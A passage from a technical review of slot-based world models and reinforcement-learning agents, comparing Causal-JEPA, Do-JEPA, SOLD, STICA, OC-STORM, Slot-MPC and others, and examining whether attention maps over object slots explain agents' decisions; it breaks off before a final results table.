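In this test, ALOE receives a prediction of the original video, in which the object is still present, and learns from labelled answers to infer what would have happened without it. The test does not remove the object from the model's latent state and roll forward. The higher accuracy therefore shows that the slots became more useful for answering these questions, but not that deleting the red cube's slot would produce the right future. Deleting it might not even be possible, because *Do-JEPA* reports that the best overlap between slots from these two kinds of encoder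 and the objects named in CLEVRER's questions was only 0.075.

**Planning with few numbers.** In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Causal-JEPA describes each time step with six vectors of 128 numbers, covering four slots, the action and the agent's own state. DINO-WM, a world model that works on image patches, uses 196 vectors of 384 numbers. Causal-JEPA therefore has 768 input numbers instead of 75,264, or 1.02% as many. The planning success rates, in %, were:

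| Model | Success |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM, image patches | 91.33 |
| DINO-WM's predictor with slots | 60.67 |
| Causal-JEPA's predictor, no hidden slots | 76.00 |
| Causal-JEPA, one hidden slot | 88.67 |

Planning for 50 trajectories took 673 seconds with Causal-JEPA and 5,763 with DINO-WM. If the success rates come from three runs of 50 trajectories, as the timings do, DINO-WM succeeded on four more trajectories out of 150. Hiding two of the four slots lowered Causal-JEPA's success rate to 82.67%. Nazirjonov and colleagues later found that hiding slots helped only when the encoder was weak.

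**What "causal" means here.** The researchers prove that the best possible prediction of a hidden slot depends only on a smallest sufficient set of other variables, which they call its influence neighbourhood, N(i):

E[z_t^i | everything visible] = E[z_t^i | N(i)]

A model that ignores the variables in this neighbourhood cannot reach the lowest possible error. But the neighbourhood may include effects as well as causes, since ball 2's motion after a collision helps to locate ball 1 before it. It may also include objects that share a hidden cause. The paper uses "causal" for predictive dependencies that run forward in time, "rather than claims of causal identifiability". It does not test the neighbourhoods on data with known causal graphs.

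### Running the same world twice

Do-JEPA (September 2026) changes what happens in the world instead of what the model sees. The researchers save the complete state of a simulator, including its random numbers, and run it twice. One run uses an action a, and the other uses a reference action a₀, usually doing nothing. Since everything else is the same, the difference between the two latent futures is the effect of the action:

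Δz = z(a) − z(a₀)

The model predicts both futures, and an effect loss penalises the squared gap between its predicted Δz and the true one. If each object has its own slot, the pair of futures also provides labels for where the action enters and how its effect spreads. For example, if the squared changes in three slots one step after a push are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, a support loss trains the action mask to put 90% of its weight on the first slot and 10% on the second. If another slot starts to change one step after the first, the method labels the link between them as active. Other losses train the model to predict no effect on objects that did not respond, and to predict the same effect in scenes that differ only in irrelevant details.

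**Finding the pushed object.** The clearest test uses a synthetic system with given variables, where each slot holds one true object or one irrelevant "nuisance" variable. Four objects sit on a ring, and each can affect the next. The action pushes near one of them without naming it. Three nuisance variables are strongly correlated with the action in training, and the test reverses the correlation. The table shows how often the mask's largest weight was on the pushed object:

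| Training | Pushed object found | Prediction error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | 0% | 8.70 |
| Sparse mask and effect loss | 0% | 8.55 |
| Sparse mask, effect loss and support loss | 99.95% | 3.43 |
| No action mask, with effect loss | – | 2.67 |

The sparse mask selected exactly one slot, as intended, but it was always a nuisance slot. The effect loss did not help because a later part of the network can move the action's effect to the right object wherever the action enters. Choosing the model by prediction error would favor the one without an action mask, which doesn't identify where the action enters. The version with the support loss also used a different mask setting, which the researchers did not test on its own, so the improvement may not be due to the support loss alone.

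The AUROC measures how often a model ranks a true link above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels for the order in which objects respond raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.975. Keeping every link with an average strength above 0.5 then recovered exactly the four links of the ring in all three training runs.

This works only if the frames are close enough together to show which object moves first. If A pushes B and B pushes C between two frames, the result looks the same as A pushing both. In a similar ring of six objects, the F1 score for individual links (where 1 is perfect) was 0.999 when the observations included every stage of the effect. It dropped to 0.549 when two stages happened between observations and to 0.337 when four did, while prediction error hardly changed.

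**Results from pixels.** The evidence is weaker when the model starts from images:

| Setting | Latent state | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ring | Given variables, one per slot | Finds the pushed object and the links |
| Push-T images, frozen encoder | Four learned slots | Better than hiding slots, but mostly no better than the same data without the extra losses |
| Push-T images, trained end to end | One undivided vector | Error in the predicted effect on the block 13.5% lower, with natural action sequences |
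| CausalWorld images, trained end to end | One undivided vector | Error in the predicted effect about 20% lower when the physics changes |

With learned slots, Do-JEPA predicted the block's position with an error of 27.2 pixels, compared with 39.0 for a model trained by hiding slots. But a control model that received both simulator runs as ordinary examples, without comparing them, had an error of 24.9 pixels. It also predicted the action's effect on the block slightly better than Do-JEPA did. Most of the improvement over hiding slots therefore seems to come from the extra data.

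The two end-to-end results support the effect loss as a way of training world models, since they compare it with the same kind of control. But the latent state in both is a single vector of 192 numbers, with no slots for the action to enter and no links to recover, so they don't show whether learned slots correspond to objects.

In CausalWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes a block, training from scratch with the effect loss raised the error in predicting what actually happens by 51% to 53%. Reducing the weight of the effect loss to a quarter lowered this increase to about 10% and kept about two thirds of the gain under changed physics. Adding the effect loss to an already trained model changed the error in predicting what actually happens by −4% to +2% and still cut the error in predicted effects by 8% to 13%.

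Better predictions of effects did not improve planning. A trained Push-T planner succeeded in 87.7% of 600 episodes with the loss added through a small extra module, and in 87.8% without it.

### What each kind of intervention establishes

The earlier example of a hidden magnet dragging two steel balls shows how the three approaches differ.

| Intervention | With the magnet and two balls | What it can establish |
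|---|---|---|
| Edit ball 1's slot in a trained model | If the prediction for ball 2 changes, the model uses ball 1 to predict it | How the model makes its predictions |
| Hide ball 1's slot during training | The model learns to infer ball 1 from ball 2 | Which objects help to predict each other |
| Push ball 1 in one of two simulator runs | Ball 2 moves the same way in both runs | What the push changes in the world |

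Hiding slots would strengthen the false link between the balls. Paired runs would provide training data against it, but researchers would still have to edit the trained model's slots to check whether the link was gone. The simulator also supplies the correct answer for that check, as it did for Sood and Lee. To test deleting a slot, researchers would have to remove the object from the saved state instead of changing the action.

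All of this requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. On a real table, two attempts never start in quite the same position or undergo the same random disturbances, so the difference between them is a noisy and possibly biased estimate of the action's effect.

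## Does attention over slots explain an agent's decisions?

Editing a slot in a world model tests what the model's predictions depend on. An agent that learns in imagination also has a policy network and a value network, or critic. Recent slot-based agents use attention in both networks, and researchers show the attention weights as heat maps of the objects the agent was "looking at". An object with a high attention weight may have had no effect on the action, even though the maps often look sensible.

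### How a policy reads a set of slots

A policy has to turn several slots, in no fixed order, into one action. The usual solution adds an extra learned vector, the output token. The network compares this token's query q with a key for each slot, then averages the slots' value vectors:

α_k = exp(q · key(z^k) / √D) / Σ_l exp(q · key(z^l) / √D)

o = Σ_k α_k value(z^k)

The attention weights α_k add up to 1, and the last layers compute the action from the attention output o. Each slot contributes its weight times its value to o, but a heat map shows only the weights.

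Suppose a robot moves right when o is positive, left when it is negative, and not at all when it is zero. Slot 1 has a weight of 0.9 and slot 2 has a weight of 0.1, so slot 1 dominates the map. If someone deletes a slot, the other one gets the full weight of 1:

| Case | Value of slot 1 | Value of slot 2 | o | o without slot 1 | o without slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 adds nothing | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
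| Both slots hold the same information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first case, the robot moves right with or without slot 1, and only deleting slot 2 stops it. The map therefore highlights the wrong slot. Slot 1 does have a side effect, because it takes weight away from slot 2. If o set the robot's speed instead of its direction, deleting slot 1 would make it move ten times faster.

In the second case, both slots describe the same block, perhaps because the model split it or because information leaked between slots. Deleting either slot alone doesn't change what the robot does, but deleting both would stop it. The attention map correctly marks the block as important, while a test that deletes one slot at a time would wrongly suggest that the block doesn't matter.

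*Order in the Court* (2021) describes a partial remedy by Kobayashi and colleagues, which accounts for the size of the transformed vectors as well as the attention weights. This would correct the map in the first case but not reveal the duplicate in the second.

### SOLD

In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2025) built an agent that learns its behaviour entirely from imagined rollouts of a slot-based world model. They first trained SAVi on about a million frames of random behaviour. They kept training it while the agent learned, because random actions rarely lift a block off the table. When they froze SAVi instead, the image of a lifted block dissolved.

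SOLD's transition model is a transformer that takes all past slots and actions as input. It builds on the video predictor described earlier, which separates each object's own motion from its interactions. The training loss adds the error in the predicted slots to the error in the decoded image, and the model trains on its own predictions, as SlotFormer does.

The reward predictor, actor and critic each use a Slot Aggregation Transformer. At every time step, the transformer has one output token and four register tokens, which are spare vectors for intermediate results. The output token can attend to slots from any earlier step, although a built-in bias favours recent ones. The actor outputs the mean and spread of each number in the action, such as the gripper's direction of movement. The actor trains on rollouts of 15 steps.

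Mosbach and colleagues designed eight tasks in which a simulated robot arm reaches for, pushes or picks up an object. In the Specific tasks, the target has a known colour or, in the "relative" version, is the reddest object. In the Distinct tasks, it is the object whose colour differs from all the others, or the only one without a matching partner in the "groups" version. The table gives success rates in %, averaged over three training runs:

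| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, specific | 87.4 | 97.6 | 83.2 | 97.9 |
| Reach, relative | 45.6 | 79.1 | 39.2 | 91.1 |
| Push, specific | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| Pick, specific | 96.7 | 87.6 | 22.9 | 85.8 |
| Reach, distinct | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 91.8 |
| Reach, groups | 13.9 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 69.6 |
| Push, distinct | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 80.6 |
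| Pick, distinct | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 56.4 |

SOLD has a large advantage where the agent has to compare objects, but DreamerV3 does better at pushing and picking up a block of known colour. The results for picking up the odd one out varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points for SOLD and 36 for DreamerV3. The version without slots does not isolate the effect of slots well, because it may be a weak design. Mosbach and colleagues gave it about 60 million parameters, five times as many as SOLD, but it did much worse than DreamerV3, which has no slots either.

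Attention Rollout combines the attention weights from all the layers to show what the actor attends to, and the result is used to colour each object's mask. In one example, the robot has to push a green cube to a place marked by a red sphere. The actor attends mainly to the robot and the cube, and little to the other blocks. The sphere has been hidden for 15 steps, but the actor attends to the last frame in which it was visible, despite the bias towards recent slots. Training had to overcome that bias, so this is better evidence of a learned strategy than attention to a visible object would be.

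But they did not remove the cube or its slot to see whether the action changed. The example also comes from a Specific task, where the other blocks are irrelevant. In the Distinct tasks, the target depends on every object. If two blocks are blue and one is red, the red one is the target, but recolouring one blue block red makes the remaining blue block the target. An attention map of a Distinct task that highlighted only the target would therefore omit most of the reason for choosing it, because the network would have compared the blocks in earlier steps.

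### STICA

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) goes further by building an estimate of each object's relevance into the attention. Its agent, STICA, represents each moment with a separate token for each of five slots, the action and the previous reward. A transformer uses these tokens to predict the next slots, the reward and whether the episode continues. A separate learned vector stores the static background and the agent's own body, so the slots don't have to. Unlike SOLD, STICA learns its slots while it learns the task, without pretraining.

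The policy and value networks are also transformers. For each slot, a small network estimates a causality score p_k between 0 and 1, the probability that the slot holds an object relevant to the decision. STICA multiplies the ordinary attention weights by factors based on these scores and rescales them to add up to 1. Multiplying out the matrices in the paper gives these factors:

- output token reading slot k: p_k
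- slot i reading slot j: p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

Suppose the output token gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.4 to the green button the agent should press and 0.4 to a yellow one. If the green button's score is 0.9 and the yellow one's is 0.1, multiplying each button's weight by its score gives 0.36 and 0.04, while the output token's own weight stays at 0.2. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the weights are 33% for the output token, 60% for the green button and 7% for the yellow one.

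The irrelevant slots can still affect the decision unless every score is exactly 0 or 1. In the example, the green button's slot reads the yellow button's slot with a factor of 0.18, and the networks have ten layers through which information can pass. SPARTAN's closed links, by contrast, block information completely.

Nishimoto and Matsubara state that they use "causality" to mean dependency between tokens, not causality in the sense of causal inference. The scores therefore show which slots the network has learned to use. They do not come from experiments that remove an object and observe the effect.

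The main tests use Safety Gym, a set of 3D tasks in which an agent with a first-person camera moves to a goal area or presses the right button among several. The benchmark also counts safety failures, but Nishimoto and Matsubara report only rewards. The table averages their final scores over three runs, for the four tasks of each type. TWM is the model without slots on which they built STICA:

| Agent | Goal tasks | Button tasks |
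|---|---|---|
| STICA | 15.7 | 9.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| TWM | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| TD-MPC2 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

STICA's overall lead over DreamerV3 comes from the button tasks, where the agent must tell the target from similar objects. On the goal tasks, DreamerV3 is slightly ahead on average because it scores much higher on the simplest one. In a separate set of fixed-camera tasks, STICA pushed a particular object to a goal in 33% of attempts, compared with 16% for DreamerV3.

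STICA was also tested with parts removed on two of the button tasks. Replacing the undivided latent state with slots helped only slightly when the policy and value networks stayed the same. Letting these networks read the slots through transformers helped noticeably, and adding the causality scores brought a substantial further gain. This suggests that a large part of the benefit came from how the agent used the slots, not from better predictions alone.

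The scores also made the attention maps more selective. Without them, both networks spread their attention over many objects. With them, the value network attended almost exclusively to the target, while the policy network also gave some weight to other objects. But the scores directly scale the weights shown in the maps, so the sharper maps are partly a result of the design. The higher rewards show that this selectivity helps with the task, but not that any particular map is correct.

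Another finding suggests that attention maps can miss information the networks use. When the researchers removed the separate background vector, the background slot still contained traces of objects, and both networks attended to it. The researchers suggest that the networks were using this leaked information, but a reader of the map would think the agent was attending to the background.

Nishimoto and Matsubara did not test STICA on two further tasks in which the target changes from episode to episode, because they considered the tasks a poor fit for its attention. In one, the agent must find the odd one out, as in SOLD's Distinct tasks. Scoring each object makes sense when green buttons always matter, but it is less clear what the score should be when an object matters only in comparison with the others.

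### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text models have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions.

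Neither was consistently true. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. In one comparison, they checked the attention weights against a leave-one-out test, which deletes each word in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. The average agreement on IMDB film reviews was only about 0.3. In one negative review, the weights highlighted the word "waste", but they found very different weights that highlighted "was" and produced the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights also barely changed the prediction.

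In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the rest of the model and treated each one as if it could vary independently, so the alternative weights might be ones the trained network would never produce. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this possibility, and also that a prediction could have several valid explanations. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. A weaker definition might require only a plausible account of the prediction, but someone who wants to know what would change an agent's behaviour needs a stricter one.

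Several of the objections carry over to slots. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was the main problem, because its encoding of each word can contain information about all the others. When they used a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, agreement with the leave-one-out test was about 0.375 higher on average. Slot-based agents are closer to the recurrent case, because slots exchange information in SAVi's predictor and in the layers of a policy transformer. By the last layer, the token that began as the cube's slot may also describe the goal. Duplicate slots for an object can hide its importance too, as in the example above.

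Other objections to treating attention as an explanation are weaker here because there are so few slots. Testing every combination of words in an average IMDB review is impractical, since its 179 words form 15,931 pairs alone. STICA has five slots, so a researcher can test all 32 combinations of slots to keep or delete at each moment. SOLD is harder to test this way because its actor also reads past slots, and a researcher has to delete an object from the whole history.

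A slot may also match something a person could remove from the scene, whereas deleting a word often leaves an unnatural sentence. Attention also matched Jain and Wallace's expectations better when a few words were decisive, as in medical notes that indicate diabetes. The same may be true of a task with a single target of known colour, but this is an untested guess.

### Tests that would support an explanation

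Both sides' concerns suggest changing the input and letting the network recompute its own weights, instead of editing the weights by hand. Suppose a robot moves right and the map highlights a green cube. As with edits to a world model, researchers can either remove the cube in the simulator or empty its slot, then check whether the action changes. The two tests can disagree:

| Remove the cube from the scene | Empty its slot | Likely explanation |
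|---|---|---|
| Action changes | Action changes | The slot carries information about the cube that the decision uses |
| Action changes | No change | Another slot also describes the cube |
| No change | Action changes | The slot contains something besides the cube, or the empty slot confuses the network |
| No change | No change | The cube did not affect this action, despite its high weight |

An agent might react badly to any missing slot, so the test needs controls, such as emptying a randomly chosen slot with the same attention weight. If two slots both have a weight of 0.3 but only one affects the action, the weight is not a reliable measure of influence. The test suits SOLD because its spare slots stay empty in scenes with few objects, so an empty slot is a familiar input. In STICA, spare slots tend to hold a piece of the horizon, which could serve as the replacement.

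Researchers should also repeat the tests in many situations and on agents trained from different random starting weights. These agents' attention maps may differ because the agents learned different strategies, so a difference alone would not prove the maps wrong. But the agents' responses to removed objects should then differ in the same way.

Neither the SOLD nor the STICA paper reports these tests, and no published study seems to have run them on a slot-based agent. The closest evidence comes from agents that use pixels. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) examined agents that had learned to play Pong well. Importance maps, which show how much each part of the image matters to the decision, highlighted the ball and both paddles. That suggests a sensible strategy, but the agents' scores fell to the level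 of random play when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing.

The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so the vertical positions of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. The agents could therefore place their own paddle by watching the opponent. The map did highlight the opponent's paddle, but it did not show that the agents could not play without it, and a viewer could easily assume that they were tracking the ball. Matching every slot to the right object would not have prevented this mistake.

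### Agents that decide from named properties

Delfosse and colleagues avoided relying on maps by building agents, called SCoBots, that choose actions from properties people have already named. The properties come from OCAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), a tool for Atari games that lists each object's category, position, size and colour. It reads these from the game's memory or finds them by colour in the image.

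SCoBots pass these properties through fixed functions that people chose, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. The method first trains a small neural network to choose actions from the results, then converts it into a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, the tree chose "right" because the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. Each branch the tree follows is a step in making the decision, whereas an attention map shows only part of the calculation.

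In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, which is how the researchers found the shortcut. They removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. With slots, the same repair would require knowing which slot held the opponent and that no other slot contained its position.

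Delfosse and colleagues (2024) report that guided SCoBots, for which people had removed unimportant properties and sometimes added rewards, matched or beat pixel-based agents on all nine games tested. Without this guidance, SCoBots did worse than random play in the skiing game. The researchers also acknowledge that a list of objects is not enough for games such as MsPacman, where the agent needs to know the layout of the maze.

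The approach also depends on being given accurate objects. In seven games, the version of OCAtari that reads the game's memory had an average F1 score of 94% for detecting objects, compared with 77% and 31% for two methods that learn to find objects without labels. SCoBots may tolerate some errors. When the researchers made the detector miss 5% of objects and added a few pixels of noise to the positions, a neural version of SCoBots got noticeably worse in only one game. They did not report this test for the decision trees, which are the version a person can read.

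## Do agents with object slots perform worse?

An agent with slots might score lower, need more experience to reach the same score, take longer to train or to choose each action, or learn less reliably. It can also do better on one of these measures and worse on another. On Push-T, for example, Causal-JEPA planned more than eight times as fast as a model without slots but succeeded slightly less often.

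In most published comparisons, agents with slots score about as well as agents without them. They do much better when the task is to compare objects, but they are still weak at tasks that involve grasping. However, few of these comparisons use agents that differ only in whether they have slots.

### Tasks that require comparing objects

Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested slots in agents that have no world model. They first trained slot encoders on a million unlabelled images. Then they trained a policy with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from experience without predicting future states. In four of their five tasks, the agent is a red ball among simple 2D shapes:

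- In Object Goal, the ball must reach a blue square without touching anything else.
- In Object Interaction, it must push the blue square into a goal area.
- In Object Comparison, it must find the one object that has no duplicate.
- In Property Comparison, it must find the one object whose colour or shape no other object shares.

The fifth task, Object Reaching, uses a 3D simulation in which a robot finger must touch a blue cube before any other. The 2D scenes are simple enough for existing methods to separate the objects, so a low score on those tasks would not be due only to bad slots.

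The table compares the best slot encoder, SLATE, which combines Slot Attention with a transformer decoder, with an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) that learns together with the policy. The numbers are success rates in %:

| Task | SLATE slots | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Object Goal, four objects | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| Object Goal, six objects | 95.0 | 74.6 |
| Object Interaction | 78.7 | about 80 |
| Object Comparison | 95.0 | 20.7 |
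| Property Comparison | 92.7 | 26.3 |

The slots made a large difference only where the agent had to compare objects or ignore many of them. On the two comparison tasks, SLATE did about as well as an agent that received the true object properties. Dividing the image into regular patches instead of objects did not help. Agents that read patches through the same kind of transformer scored only about 22% on Object Comparison.

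Performance also depends on the network that reads the slots and on the type of slot. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple feed-forward network, SLATE's score on Object Comparison fell from 98% to 24%. Plain Slot Attention matched SLATE on the comparison tasks but failed on Object Interaction, even in a larger version.

The agents with slots needed less experience than the other agents on the comparison tasks but more than the CNN agent on Object Interaction. The CNN agent's lead on that task was larger in hours than in steps because SLATE takes more computation. On the 3D task, SLATE sometimes split objects and did not capture the finger accurately, but its agent still learned faster than the CNN agent.

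Later agents combine slots with a world model and Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences inside the model and mostly explores the branches that look best so far. COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, uses this approach on Yoon and colleagues' five tasks and three others. Its policy and value networks multiply the attention to each slot by STICA's relevance scores.

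Nishimoto and Matsubara excluded odd-one-out tasks from their STICA tests because they expected those scores to work poorly on such tasks. COMET nevertheless learned faster and reached higher final scores than its rivals on both comparison tasks. However, in a published example from Property Comparison, its value network ranked the agent and the target incorrectly relative to other objects, so good results on a task do not guarantee a trustworthy map.

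COMET's advantage is smaller on other tasks. It performed about as well as the other agents on Object Interaction and on a shooting game where nearly every object matters. It did only moderately well at pushing and lifting a cube. Averaged over all eight tasks, it led during the early stages of training, and the paper claims an advantage only for those stages.

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its agent, ObjectZero, is based on EfficientZeroV2, a strong agent that plans with tree search over an undivided latent state. ObjectZero replaces the image encoder with a frozen slot encoder and the other networks with GNNs, but keeps the search and nearly all the settings. Over three runs, it performed about as well as EfficientZeroV2 on both tasks, Object Reaching and lifting a block, and slightly better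 than DreamerV3 at lifting.

### Atari games with hand-marked objects

Tasks built around a few coloured shapes suit slots. Atari games are a more varied test. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) added object information to STORM, a world model similar to DreamerV3 but with a transformer.

The OC-STORM agent relies on a person to identify objects rather than discovering them itself. For each game, the person marks the important objects, such as the ball and the two paddles in Pong, in 6 to 12 frames. Cutie, a pretrained video segmentation network, then tracks the objects and produces a vector of 2,048 numbers for each. The world model receives these vectors along with a small copy of the whole screen. It uses one kind of attention across the objects at each moment and another across time for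 each object.

Zhang and colleagues trained the agents on only 100,000 samples per game, so the scores also measure how efficiently the agents use data. They report human-normalised scores:

score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

OC-STORM averaged 134.8% over 26 games and five runs, compared with 114.2% for STORM. The medians were almost equal, at 43.8% and 42.5%. OC-STORM scored higher in 18 games and lower in seven, and both scored zero in Freeway.

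More than half of OC-STORM's gain over STORM in mean human-normalized score comes from one game, Krull. Random play scores 1,598 in Krull and a human scores 2,666, so every additional 1,068 points count as 100%. STORM's 6,522 points become 461%, and OC-STORM's 9,715 become 760%. Without Krull, OC-STORM's lead in the mean would shrink from 20.6 percentage points to about 9. Adding the same object vectors to DreamerV3 had a similar effect, raising the mean from 106.6% to 119.4% and the median from 33.2% to 42.6%.

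The benefit also depends on whether the segmentation network can find the objects. In the 13 games where it reliably found everything relevant, the mean rose from 147.7% to 186.2%. In the other 13, it rose only from 80.8% to 83.4%. Cutie has trouble with identical objects, and object vectors describe walls and corridors poorly, so OC-STORM keeps the image of the screen.

Zhang and colleagues also tested boss fights in Hollow Knight, a modern game with a cluttered, moving background. STORM reproduced the background accurately but not the player or the boss. With about three hours of play, OC-STORM learned considerably faster than STORM and did better in most fights, especially the harder ones. STORM still learned a good policy in some fights.

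### Experience the learning curves leave out

A slot agent can appear to need less experience because some of its training happened earlier. COMET's slot encoder learned from a million images of random behaviour for Object Reaching, and from 300,000 images for lifting a block. The comparison of agents covers 500,000 steps on each task, which appear not to include these images. UniZero, the main rival without slots, had to learn both to process images and to act within those 500,000 steps.

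This may not matter in practice, since images of random behaviour are easy to collect in a simulator and one encoder can serve several tasks. Yoon and colleagues used the same image set for all four 2D tasks. On a physical robot, however, random movements also take time and may never lift an object.

In the other comparisons, the agents learn from different kinds of data. OC-STORM uses human annotations and a segmentation network trained on large collections of natural images. Slot-MPC, a planner described below, learns partly from expert demonstrations but receives no rewards, while DreamerV3 in the same comparison receives rewards and can explore for itself. The results show what each combination can achieve, but not how much data the slots alone save.

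### Time to choose an action

Planning speed is the clearest advantage of slots. Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, use a SAVi encoder with four slots of 128 numbers each, or 512 numbers in all. DINO-WM, the planner that works on image patches, needs 75,264. Slot-MPC receives a picture of the goal, such as a finished stack of blocks, and adjusts its actions to reduce

J = ‖Ŝ_{t+H} − S_goal‖²

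where Ŝ_{t+H} contains the slots predicted at the end of a rollout of H steps and S_goal the slots of the goal picture. Before comparing them, it pairs up the slots that are most alike, because their order can change.

Slot-MPC improves a single action sequence by gradient descent, whereas many planners sample hundreds of sequences and keep the best. At each step, it computes how a small change to each action would change J. It starts with a sensible sequence from a policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations.

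One planning step took 0.42 seconds on the simpler tasks, compared with 144 seconds for DINO-WM. About a tenfold speed-up came from the new planner, since the same slot model took 4.2 seconds with a sampling planner. The remaining factor of 34 mainly reflects the slot model's smaller latent state, although the two models' sampling planners were not identical.

Speed is only useful if the plans work, and the version with the sampling planner succeeded in at most 4% of attempts. The table gives success rates in % over 50 episodes for each task. In Stack the robot places one block on another, and in Square it fits a nut over a peg:

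| Method | Button press | Lever pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| Same method without slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Slots and imitation policy, no planning | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
| Slots and planning, no imitation policy | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 64 | 56 | 30 | 0 |
| DINO-WM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is good evidence for slots, because the rest of the method stays the same. Slots made little difference on the two easier tasks but roughly doubled the success rate on Stack and raised it from 4% to 22% on Square. Planning added at most six percentage points to the imitation policy's success rate. The gap between Slot-MPC and DreamerV3 on Stack is only six episodes out of 50.

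DINO-WM's zeros are less informative, because they may have little to do with its lack of slots. It solved 91% of the Push-T tasks in the comparison with Causal-JEPA. Spieler and colleagues gave it full-length tasks, no information about the robot's own position and no demonstrations to start from. They found that even on the short segments used in *DINO-WM* (2024), its success fell significantly without the position information and over longer horizons.

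More slots would reduce the speed advantage. ObjectZero's GNN sends a message from every slot to every other slot, so five slots need 20 messages and fifty need 2,450. Vakhitov and colleagues warn that this could slow training considerably in rooms with many objects. COMET, whose attention computation also grows with the square of the number of slots, took about 18 hours for 500,000 steps on one high-end graphics processor.

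### Grasping and unstable learning

The clearest failure is that of DLPWM, an agent with an unusually readable latent state. Ferraro and colleagues built it on the latent particles described earlier, whose entries are labelled. They compared it with DreamerV3 on lifting a cube and on a second task with cubes, rings and L-shaped blocks in three colours. Seven combinations of shape and colour appeared in training, and two were held back for testing.

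The table shows LPIPS (lower is better) for redrawing the current image and for predicting 15 steps ahead:

| Scenes | Redrawing: DLPWM / DreamerV3 | Predicting: DLPWM / DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cube lifting | 0.038 / 0.050 | 0.080 / 0.080 |
| Familiar objects | 0.066 / 0.102 | 0.110 / 0.122 |
| New combinations | 0.064 / 0.096 | 0.118 / 0.118 |

On this evidence, DLPWM is at least as good a world model as DreamerV3, but its policies did worse on cube lifting. They learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps, then struggled to grasp and lift it. Ferraro and colleagues saw the same problem whether they combined the particles with a GNN or a transformer.

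They looked for the cause in the particles and found that the cube's entries changed before the arm touched it, as described earlier. They suggest that these disturbances, and occasional identity drift, gave the policy unreliable information when it needed to be precise. They did not test this by correcting the entries to see whether grasping improved, although they propose feeding the policy a smoothed copy of each particle. An approaching arm can also hide part of the cube from the camera, so some of the change may reflect what the image showed. The experiments used only two runs of each version, which is too few to tell how often training would fail.

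Other agents have had trouble at the same stage. In COMET's published rollouts on the Object Interaction task, predictions became inaccurate when objects came close together, and the slots computed from the real images also stopped matching the earlier ones. On the lifting and pushing tasks, its encoder sometimes merged the cube with the background.

Agents with slots can still lift objects. ObjectZero, using DINOSAUR slots, matched EfficientZeroV2 on a similar task, and SOLD usually picked up a block of known colour. Small errors in a slot may be harmless until the fingers close around an object, when a position error of a few pixels can cause a miss.

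### Better slots and better planning

If inaccurate slots cause some of these failures, improving the slots should improve the agent. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested this in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (August 2026). They saved a SlotContrast encoder at different points in its training, so that the versions differed in how well their slots separated the objects. For each version, they trained the same kind of world model and used the same planner. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, samples again around them, and repeats this 30 times.

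On Push-T, planning success rose with slot quality and then levelled off, and its correlation was 0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mBO. Mask quality is therefore a good guide to planning success, but these correlations don't prove that cleaner masks caused it. An encoder that trains for longer may also store more accurate positions and angles, which FG-ARI and mBO do not measure.

On OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success levelled off much earlier. The caution about small objects applies here, because the large arm dominates the mask scores. The benchmark also leaves less room for improvement, because an agent that acts at random succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 2% on Push-T. The random success rate is high because the cube only has to end up within 4 cm of its target, and the arm can be anywhere.

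Nazirjonov and colleagues then compared SlotContrast with VideoSAUR, the encoder that Causal-JEPA uses, whose slots on Push-T split objects and mix them with the background. They also varied two aids from Causal-JEPA: hiding slots during training, and giving the model the agent's own position as numbers. These are the success rates on Push-T in %, over three runs of 50 attempts:

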